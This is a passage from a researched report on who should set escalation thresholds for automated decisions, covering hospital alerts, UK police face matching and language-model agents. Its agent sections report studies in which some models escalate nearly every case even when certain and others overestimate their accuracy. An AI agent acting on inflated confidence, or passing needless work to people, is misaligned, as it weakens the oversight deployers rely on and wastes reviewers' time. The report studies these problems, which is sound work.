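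Thoma thinks both answers to the moral proxy problem have serious drawbacks. Systems that copy cautious users will almost certainly produce worse results overall. If systems ignore that caution, companies and governments gain control over choices on which reasonable people differ, and users have to live with decisions they would not have made. In a shorter article for the London School of Economics, Thoma writes that the right answer may depend on the context.

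Thoma also sees a problem for the popular idea that developers and users share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame a nurse when the software withholds an alert under a rule that makes sense only across 100,000 cases, or to blame a developer when the caution that users demanded leads to worse results overall. She argues that anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their point of view, and a single threshold can't always satisfy all these claims.

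### When copies of one model fail together

The near-certainty in the last row of the table depends on independence, which Thoma states as an assumption. Copies of the same model may not meet this assumption, because a faulty update or a new disease can cause errors at every site in the same week.

With 100,000 cases, luck hardly matters, but it matters a great deal whether the error rate really is 1%, because escalating everything becomes cheaper once the rate passes 1.25%. The rate could average 1% but be 0.5% in nine years out of ten and 5.5% in the tenth, when something goes wrong with every copy.

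| | Error rate | Cost of escalating none of 100,000 cases | Cost of escalating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine years in ten | 0.5% | 40,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| One year in ten | 5.5% | 440,000 hours | 100,000 hours |

Escalating no cases still takes fewer hours on average than reviewing them all, at 80,000 a year. But each year there is now a 10% chance of losing more than four times as many hours as reviewing everything would take, and adding more cases does not reduce that chance. A developer or regulator now has the same reason for caution as the single user had. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a warning from finance, where automated systems that are fast, numerous and "often correlated with one another" have contributed to sudden market crashes.

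A developer may underestimate how often its model errs. At most of the sites where researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, it ranked patients less well than Epic had reported. If a developer uses one over-optimistic error rate to set the threshold for every customer, its mistake won't average out across them.

### A proxy for the user or an off-the-shelf tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxies from off-the-shelf tools to help decide when a system should adopt its user's attitude to risk. A proxy represents its user as a personal assistant would, whereas people use an off-the-shelf tool simply to get a good result. Their work, which OpenAI funded, concerns AI agents that act with little supervision, but the distinction also applies to escalation thresholds.

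| | Proxy | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whose attitude to risk it follows | The user's, as closely as possible | One that the developer sets, perhaps with several to choose from |
| How the user stays in control | By fitting the system to their own attitude | By choosing between products or settings with known results |
| The developer's main duties | To learn the user's attitude accurately and block reckless settings | To test each setting, publish its results and leave out unreasonable ones |

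Whether a proxy or a tool is better depends partly on why people care about risk. If a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins, the adviser has harmed a client who minds having such risks taken, but not one who cares only about the money. A proxy therefore suits people who care about the risk itself, while a tool may be enough for those who care only about the result.

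A good off-the-shelf tool would let deployers choose a threshold the way investors choose a retirement fund. In an example from the investment firm Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have returned 10%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Experts choose which portfolios to offer, and the investor picks one after seeing its record. Annalise's chest X-ray software offers a similar choice of five operating points. But to choose as an investor does, a hospital would need to know how many cases each point would miss and how many alerts it would cause on the hospital's own wards.

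Hospital alerts mostly fit the tool model, since nobody expects a sepsis score to stand in for a particular nurse. Under that model, the developer's duty of care begins with testing. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence, which is failing to notice a risk, from recklessness, which is knowing about a risk and not taking adequate precautions. By that standard, a developer is negligent if it ships an untested default, and reckless if it knows its default misses many cases at some kinds of hospital and doesn't warn them.

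Under either model, the developer should also make clear who is responsible for what, and hand over decisions while a person still has time to act. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and the replacement system delayed hard braking by a second, partly to avoid false alarms. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, but prosecutors charged only the driver. A hospital alert can shift blame to a nurse in the same way if the nurse has too many other alerts to check.

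### Who speaks for the deployer

Attitudes to risk vary within a hospital. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explored these differences with 13 radiologists at seven sites in Denmark and Kenya. Over 19 sessions, the radiologists tried mock-ups and prototypes of software that detects problems on chest X-rays. The final prototype let them change the threshold overall or for each kind of finding.

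A senior radiologist at a large Kenyan hospital described a conflict with management. Private hospitals in Kenya face more lawsuits than public ones, so the administration would want the software to "catch it all", which would irritate some radiologists. Managers worry about the legal cost of a miss, while radiologists spend their own time on false alarms, so one would expect each group to give more weight to the error that affects it more.

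The same radiologist, who had administrative experience, did not want to set the threshold for the whole department, because colleagues differ in ability and should choose for themselves. Both junior and senior radiologists preferred a high threshold for trainees, because an uncertain suggestion could confuse someone still learning. The least experienced radiologists might therefore get the fewest prompts, which could help their training but harm a patient whose X-ray shows something subtle. In these hospitals, a senior colleague usually has to approve a trainee's report, which reduces that risk.

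The radiologists also wanted different thresholds for different findings. Several would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung, which may need a chest tube at once, than for scarring, which is less urgent. One worried less about missing an infection, because a doctor may treat it from the symptoms even if the X-ray looks normal. These preferences rest on medical knowledge of how harmful each miss would be, so managers would be poorly placed to set the thresholds alone.

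Workload mattered too, but a heavier workload didn't always call for a higher threshold. A radiologist at a busy hospital thought a lower threshold would help on Fridays, so that no critical X-ray waited over the weekend, when few doctors are on call. A rule based only on staff time would raise the threshold on such a busy day, even though a miss on Friday does more harm because nobody may look at the X-ray until Monday.

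Zając and colleagues recommend letting users adjust thresholds, but the radiologists in their sessions found it hard to tell what a change would do. Even after the team added an estimate of the number of false positives, both junior and senior radiologists struggled to imagine the effect in practice. One wanted to try different settings and see how many cases the software missed or wrongly flagged. The study recorded opinions about a prototype and did not test whether radiologists who set their own thresholds make better decisions.

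With personal thresholds, two patients with identical X-rays could also get different results depending on who is on duty. This matters less when the software gives a second opinion to the radiologist reading the image than when it orders a worklist the whole department shares, since one radiologist's setting would then change how long other radiologists' patients wait. It would be better for the clinical team to set the worklist's threshold, with management deciding staffing levels.

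Letting the deployer set the threshold does not guarantee that anyone represents the patient's interests. Harvard Magazine reports that health insurers have begun to automate decisions about whether to authorise care, and that patients and clinicians have sued, arguing that opaque algorithms deny care unjustly. An insurer that uses such a system is its deployer. If the insurer alone decides which refusals a doctor reviews, it controls the threshold and also saves money when a refusal stands.

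## Judging who is fit to choose: knowledge, incentives and the means to test

A health insurer that automates refusals may be the wrong party to decide which cases a doctor reviews, even if it knows those cases very well. Fitness to set the threshold depends not only on local knowledge but also on what the party gains if the threshold is too high or too low, and whether it can measure the resulting errors.

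| Party | If too few cases reach a person | If too many cases reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hospital alert | Blame for missed patients | Complaints, and customers who turn the alerts off |
| Developer of software that replaces human review | A product that seems to save more labour | A product that seems to save little |
| Hospital | Harm to its own patients, and lawsuits | Staff time lost to false alarms |
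| Police force searching for a suspect | Fewer leads | More leads, and time spent checking wrong ones |
| Person whom the software could wrongly match | Little risk | A police inquiry, possibly an arrest |

A hospital is affected by both kinds of error, which is a good reason to trust it with the choice. That reason applies less to a police force, which notices a lost lead at once, while most of the harm from a false match falls on the person wrongly identified.

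### Who set the threshold for UK police face searches

In a retrospective face search, police submit a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, and software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns faces whose similarity score exceeds a threshold. A trained operator compares the pictures and passes any likely match to an investigator. A false match therefore puts at risk someone in the database, who may have no connection with the crime.

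The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, bought the software from the developer Cognitec and commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test it. But the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates police forces, controlled the threshold. The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that the police, as users, must decide the right balance of errors, taking account of their duty to treat people equally.

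Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes how the police used that freedom. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's review that false matches were more likely for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At the 2024 volume of 252,798 searches, that would mean about 106,000 fewer searches with a possible match each year. The NPCC acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but also recorded "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

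Better software might have made the choice less painful. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's product, released in 2020. The developer had since reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### Error rates by group

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results from 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. The first row of the table covers searches for people who were in the database. The other rows give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a false match.

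| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False match, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
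| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. This ratio is a poor guide to the harm, because lowering the threshold to 0.70 would cut it to about five while raising the false match rate for Black women from 9.9% to 71.6%. A police force that judged fairness by the ratio alone could report an improvement after a change that made false matches more common for everyone.

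The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police currently use. But the government's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that the software, at the police's operational setting, finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. The laboratory's results suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The real database is about 100 times the size of the test one, so there are many more chances of a false match at the same threshold.

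A higher threshold also has unequal effects. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. Who is wrongly matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated that at 0.70, if searches were proportional to arrests, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the false top matches. White men would still make up the largest share of those matches, at 29%.

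### What the forces lost

Many of the results lost in the fall from 56% to 14% may have been false, so the police did not necessarily lose three quarters of their suspects. If the higher threshold worked as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 92% of the people in the database and producing no false matches, about 15% of searches would have been for someone in the database. The lower threshold would have found nearly all of them, and about 41 of every 56 results it returned would have been false.

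The loss of suspects was probably larger than calculated here, because CCTV pictures are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, and a blurred picture can lower the score of a correct match. To settle the matter, the NPCC needed a count of the matches that proved correct before and after the change. Wilding and Boffey report only the number of leads, which includes wrong names that have not yet been ruled out.

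The government's defence is that an operator and an investigator check every facial recognition match before anyone acts on it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report on those checks by the police inspectorate for England and Wales. The inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

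NPCC documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. Parliament's science and technology office, POST, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

The higher threshold does not seem to have returned. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 56% before the threshold was briefly raised. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another developer, Idemia, and planned to trial it in early 2026. The laboratory found settings at which the new algorithm showed no statistically significant differences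 by age, race or gender.

### Published thresholds for live cameras

Police have been more open about live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that London's Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024. South Wales Police uses the same figure and allows a lower one only with "a full rationale". An official table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), lists the threshold, the number of faces scanned and the number of incorrect alerts for each operation at the port of Holyhead.

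This may be partly because live errors are easier to see. A wrong alert can lead an officer to stop an innocent person, who can then complain or sue. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras misidentified him and, by his account, officers detained him for 30 minutes. The police can also count these mistakes, whereas nobody can count the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. According to POST, 10 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false.

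Independent testing also helped. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory found settings for the live system with no statistically significant difference between groups, and both forces adopted them. At those settings, the system had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist. The police had a threshold that was fair by that measure and still useful, which may not have been possible with the older retrospective software.

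This openness is voluntary. Wilding and Boffey, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, found no law setting the threshold forces must use, and report that officers had previously used a setting known to misidentify Black people more often. Lindsey Chiswick, then the NPCC's lead on face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey she did not want to use a biased algorithm. But she also said that whether forces should have to test their systems, and whether they should have to use a particular setting, were "not really questions for law enforcement". Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, has described police in England and Wales as "marking their own homework" on accuracy.

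### Which hospitals test their models

Hospitals have better incentives than the police had, but many lack the means to test. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, Health Affairs, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models they had not tested for accuracy on their own patients.

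Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. So an independent hospital with little money and a purchased model is the least likely to know what its threshold does. It may also have too few cases to find out, as the two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham did.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a newer survey report from the US government's health technology office, is more encouraging. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may count partial testing differently, so the rise from 61% may overstate the improvement. The figures are also self-reported, and a hospital can calculate an AUROC without anyone reconsidering the threshold.

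Epic told its critics that each health system needs to set its own thresholds. That is reasonable advice for a hospital group with data scientists, but a hospital that can't test thresholds is likely to keep the software's default. In that case the developer in effect makes the choice without taking responsibility for it.

### The case against trusting the developer

If the developer set the threshold, its incentives would replace the deployer's. A company that sells a hospital alert may fear a lawsuit over a missed patient more than false alarms that waste another organisation's staff time. A company that sells automation has an incentive to escalate fewer cases, because every case the software hands to a person makes the product look less useful. Liability can counter that incentive, since a human reviewer may take some of the blame. These are inferences from how developers earn money and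 get sued, and they don't show that any particular company has distorted a threshold.

A developer can't see a deployer's local staffing, and its assessment of its own product isn't always reliable, as the first Epic sepsis model showed.

A developer may ship a default that it knows is wrong for a group of customers. Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%, although Amazon recommended 99% for police work. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

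Amazon's Matt Wood replied in *Thoughts on Machine Learning Accuracy* (2018) that the company had repeated the test at a 99% threshold, with a collection of faces more than 30 times as large, and found no false matches. Wood had a fair point about what the software could do. But he also confirmed that the default setting was unsuitable for police, and a customer who never read the recommendation would have used that default.

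At least one police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, did not follow the recommendation. It told Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold (Menegus, 2019, *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined by Its Only Known Police Client*). Its investigators saw the five closest faces for each search, however weak the resemblance. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition in 2020.

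The two Houston emergency departments likewise used the recommended threshold for Epic's first sepsis model with staff who, according to Epic, needed a higher one. In both cases the developer's advice didn't change what the customer did, though these cases can't show how often customers leave a default unchanged. A developer that knows a customer is a police force could set the right default when it opens the account.

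### Minimum thresholds, shared testing and publication

A binding minimum would have stopped the NPCC from reversing its decision. The laboratory's results suggest a possible level for it. In 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people outside it, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches and avoid 25 false ones. Raising it further to 0.90 would lose another 55 correct matches and avoid only two more false ones. On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good minimum unless a false match is more than about 27 times as bad as a missed one.

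But a minimum of 0.85 would be meaningless for the Idemia algorithm, because scores from different algorithms are not comparable. The laboratory also warns that poorer pictures may need a different threshold. A regulator would do better to limit the error rate itself, for example by requiring that no group's false-match rate exceed 2% in a test with realistic pictures and a full-sized database. In the published test, a threshold of 0.85 would have met that limit, but 0.80 would not. A developer could build a minimum into its product sooner, but it might lose customers to a rival that didn't. A regulator can avoid that problem by binding every seller.

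For sepsis alerts, the equivalent protection would be a minimum sensitivity, since a threshold that is too high harms patients. A national minimum would suit hospitals less well, because some have to flag a much larger share of their patients than others to catch the same share of cases. Those hospitals could have to send more alerts than their nurses can answer.

Shared testing is more useful where the deployer means well but lacks data scientists. Hospitals could send scores and outcomes to a common service, which would return the number of misses and false alarms at each threshold. Police already do something similar. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces tested their systems with the National Physical Laboratory, according to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). But the laboratory also tested the retrospective software, and police chiefs went back to the lower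 threshold knowing the results, so testing alone doesn't make a deployer care about the people its errors harm.

Publication puts some pressure on a deployer that would rather not act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias in the retrospective software only in late 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had mentioned the bias, despite the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. If the NPCC had been required to publish the reversal in October 2024, the ICO could have challenged it about a year earlier.

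The public would learn very little from the threshold alone. Essex Police published a threshold of 55 for its live cameras, but that number is on a different scale from London's 0.64. Essex also commissioned two studies of bias, which reached different conclusions, and then paused its cameras to work on the software with the developer. A useful notice would appear whenever the deployer changed the threshold, and would give the error rates for each group and the number of matches that proved correct. The body that receives the notice also needs the power to object. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent overseer for England and Wales that could enforce standards, but as of November 2026 the government had not put the proposal into law.

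## Setting thresholds for language-model agents

A police force can publish its face-matching threshold because the software gives every match a score. An AI agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks) often gives no score. An agent that handles loan applications either approves an application or refers it to a person, and the lender sees only which it did. The confidence level at which the agent acts alone depends on the model's training, so the developer has in effect set a threshold without writing it down, and may not know what it is.

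### Measuring a threshold that nobody wrote down

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured these implicit thresholds in eight models from four families. Each model used real records to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person.

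Each case came with a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be (for example, that a lender approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700). The researchers recorded how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line to the results. They called the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation the model's implicit threshold. A model with a threshold of 56% usually acts on predictions only slightly better than a coin toss, while one with a threshold of 91% usually escalates predictions unless they are very likely to be right.

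The last column of the table shows how bad an error would have to be to justify each threshold, calculated by applying the earlier cost formula in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
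| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None high enough |

A threshold over 100% means the line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would usually escalate predictions to a person even when they were certain to be right.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the test's instructions did not specify how bad an error is relative to a review. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would, without changing any settings, switch from an agent that treats an error as 11 times as bad as a review to one that treats it as twice as bad. Model size does not reliably predict caution either, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

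The exact figures are less reliable than the differences between them. Some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a straight line fits their results poorly. The cost formula also assumes that the person who takes over is always right, but a hotel manager may be no better than the software at guessing whether a guest will cancel. Implicit thresholds also depend on the subject, so a deployer would have to measure them on its own kind of work. In an extra test on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference.

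### Overconfidence

An agent seldom gets a hint about its own accuracy, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared the models' escalation rates with and without it. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also escalated 30% with a hint that it was 85% accurate, it is behaving as though it were right 85% of the time.

By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual accuracy ranged only from 75% to 80%.

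An average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A company that checked only the average would get an agent that escalated too many loan decisions and too few decisions about toxic comments.

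An overconfident agent applies a lower threshold than the deployer intended. If a deployer wants an agent to act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right, and the agent overestimates its chances by 10 points, it will act when the true chance is only 65%. A deployer can't detect this from how often the agent asks for help. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, and still escalated most of its cases.

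### Telling the agent what an error costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent how bad an error is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence stating that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They restored the hints and counted how often two of the models chose correctly between acting and escalating, with and without extra reasoning before the answer.

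| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost helped GPT-5-mini even with minimal reasoning, but it did almost nothing for Qwen unless the model also reasoned at length. A deployer can usually state the cost and allow longer reasoning without the developer's help, so it should do both. Even with both changes, GPT-5-mini got about one choice in eight wrong and Qwen about one in five. Those error rates are disappointing for such an easy test, in which the hint gave the accuracy and the model only had to work out whether it was above or below 75%.

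Retraining worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice in at least 98% of cases, whatever the wording, for cost ratios from 2 to 50. It scored 100% on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

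Without the hint, the same model's score fell to about 84%. Fine-tuning had taught it to apply a threshold but not to estimate its own accuracy. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but started from a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error was weighted as heavily as four reviews, the right answer depended on the exact accuracy, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

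A developer could train that skill into its models once for all deployers, who would then supply the cost ratio and the accuracy. The accuracy has to be measured on each deployer's own cases, so a hospital or bank using an agent would still need to do the local testing that an ordinary score requires.

### Asking newer models how confident they are

A deployer can also create a score by having the agent state its confidence as a percentage. *READY or Not* tested this with 16 agent systems, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of these systems are newer than the *Act or Escalate?* models. Each system audited 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

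The systems' confidence only weakly predicted whether their answers were right, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.71. Confidence was no better a predictor in the more accurate systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but was among the least accurate.

Some systems also gave the deployer few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values across all its answers, and the Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. No threshold can separate the good answers from the bad among those cases.

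These differences change how many cases people have to review. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to show with enough statistical confidence that at least 76% of final answers would be right, a clinic would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A buyer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference. A 76% target is also low for a clinical audit, and with a target of 85%, people would have to review more than 90% of cases with any of the systems.

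### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

A deployer can choose a threshold without understanding the model if experts check enough of its answers. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) presents a method for systems in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer. A person takes over if no answer passes within a set number of rounds. The deployer has to choose the passing score and the number of rounds.

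The method has five steps.

1. The deployer decides what share of the answers released without review may be wrong, such as 5%, and what chance it will accept of approving a rule that breaks this limit, such as 10%. It also lists the passing scores and numbers of rounds it will consider.
2. It runs the system on sample tasks, giving each task a passing score chosen at random from the list. Experts mark the first answer that passes as right or wrong. This continues until they have checked a fixed number of answers.
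3. For each rule, meaning each combination of passing score and number of rounds, it counts the checked answers that the rule would have released and how many were wrong. It then calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were exactly 5%.
4. It approves a rule only if that probability is very small. The more rules it tests, the smaller the probability has to be, because one bad rule among many could look good by luck.
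5. From the approved rules, it picks the one that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people handle every case.

Suppose a deployer considers three passing scores and up to ten rounds. Under the 5% and 10% limits, a rule that allows all ten rounds needs 88 checked answers for approval if none are wrong, and 128 if one is wrong.

Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about company financial reports, using a corrected answer key in place of live experts. The writing model was right 54% of the time at first and 89% after ten rounds. Cho and Sun considered passing scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and repeated the procedure 30 times. With 1,000 expert checks, the system answered an average of 2.5% of new questions without review. With 5,000, it answered 24.2%, and about 1.2% of those answers were wrong.

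The average with 1,000 checks was low because 27 runs approved nothing and three approved a rule requiring a perfect score within ten rounds. That rule released a quarter of all answers. The looser passing scores let through far more, so the experts spent most of their time on those. At most about 130 of every 1,000 checks concerned the strict rule, based on the published figures.

A deployer that had listed only the perfect score would have used every check on it. If the rule's true error rate was 1.2%, the deployer would have had a 90% chance of approving it with about 200 checks. A developer that has seen which passing scores work for other customers could therefore save a new customer thousands of checks by recommending one or two scores to test. The deployer would have to settle its list before seeing its own results, because the guarantee wouldn't hold if it chose afterwards.

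The limit on errors also needs more thought than it gets in the method. Cho and Sun compared their rule with one that released an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95.

| Per 1,000 questions | One perfect score | Five scores of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without review | 250 | 769 |
| Wrong answers released | 3 | 44 |
| Sent to a person | 750 | 231 |

The second rule's error rate was 5.7%, which is above the 5% limit, though the excess could be due to chance. It required 519 fewer reviews than the first rule but made 41 more errors, so it saved about 13 reviews per additional error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a review, which a deployer ignores if it picks 5% because it is a round number. If the people who take over are always right, a company that considers an error only five times as bad as a review should prefer the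 second rule, and one that considers it 50 times as bad should prefer the first.

Harder tasks require more evidence. On 1,676 difficult questions, the method approved nothing under a 5% error limit, even with 800 checks, although the strict rule's observed error rate was 1.5%. Under a 10% limit, 800 checks were enough for approval in 22 of 30 runs. A small company with few experts may therefore be unable to show yet that its system is safe, even if it is.

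The guarantee holds only if the sample tasks resemble future ones, both models stay the same, and the experts' judgement is the right standard. The limit applies to released answers as a whole, so errors could still be common for one type of question or customer. The method also treats a rounding mistake and a disastrous error alike.

### Measuring the people who take over

Cho and Sun's guarantee covers only the answers that nobody reviews. *READY or Not* adds the cases that people handle. The share of all cases that end correctly is

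(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers).

The test on patient records did not include real reviewers, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. With Sonnet 5, this assumption gave a correct result in 85.6% of cases. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, the figure would be about 80%. Under the 90% assumption, no threshold could raise overall accuracy above 90%, because the accepted answers were always less accurate than that and the reviewers were assumed to be no more accurate.

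The researchers calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to meet the 76% target. Sonnet 5 needed reviewers who were right at least 67.7% of the time, well below the assumed 90%. GPT-5.6-Luna needed 89.0%, so it would lose its approval if reviewers were more than one percentage point less accurate than assumed.

Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases may well overstate their accuracy on escalated ones. The agent escalates the cases it is least confident about, and these may be hard for people too. A hospital that knows its doctors are right 90% of the time on ordinary records can't assume the same for escalated ones. *READY or Not* recommends measuring reviewers' success directly and, if the sample is small, using the low end of the estimate's likely range. Only the deployer can do this, for example by having a second expert recheck a sample of escalated cases without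 seeing the first decision.

### OpenAI's rules on when to ask

Developers can also give their models written instructions on when to stop and ask a human. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build on its models, but in this report's terms OpenAI is the developer and the business is usually the deployer.

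OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, business customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Earlier that year, OpenAI had explained that it wants a fairly small set of rules that nobody else can override and a larger set of defaults that customers can change.

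The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required an agent to act within an agreed scope, which covered what it could do, what side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. Customers could not remove this requirement, but they could decide what the scope contained. OpenAI therefore left much of the choice of when the agent should ask to the customer or user. In one example, the agent checks its plan for a business trip, including a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, before booking anything.

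The same version told agents to ask for confirmation before potentially costly actions if an instruction looked mistaken or its source was unclear. It also warned against doing so too often, because people who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically.

None of this sets a numerical threshold, so a model still has to judge what counts as costly and how unclear an instruction must be to warrant escalation. Those judgements depend on its training, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. An escalation threshold matters most in difficult cases, but he complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in those cases.

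A deployer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by setting limits on actions instead of confidence. The 2025 version suggested recording an agent's scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the tools it may use, the latest time it may act and the most it may spend. A company could then require approval for every payment above $500, and its payment system could enforce the limit regardless of the agent's confidence. The limit would not catch small mistakes repeated thousands of times, so the company would still need to check a sample of the payments below it.

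## Putting the division of authority into law and contracts

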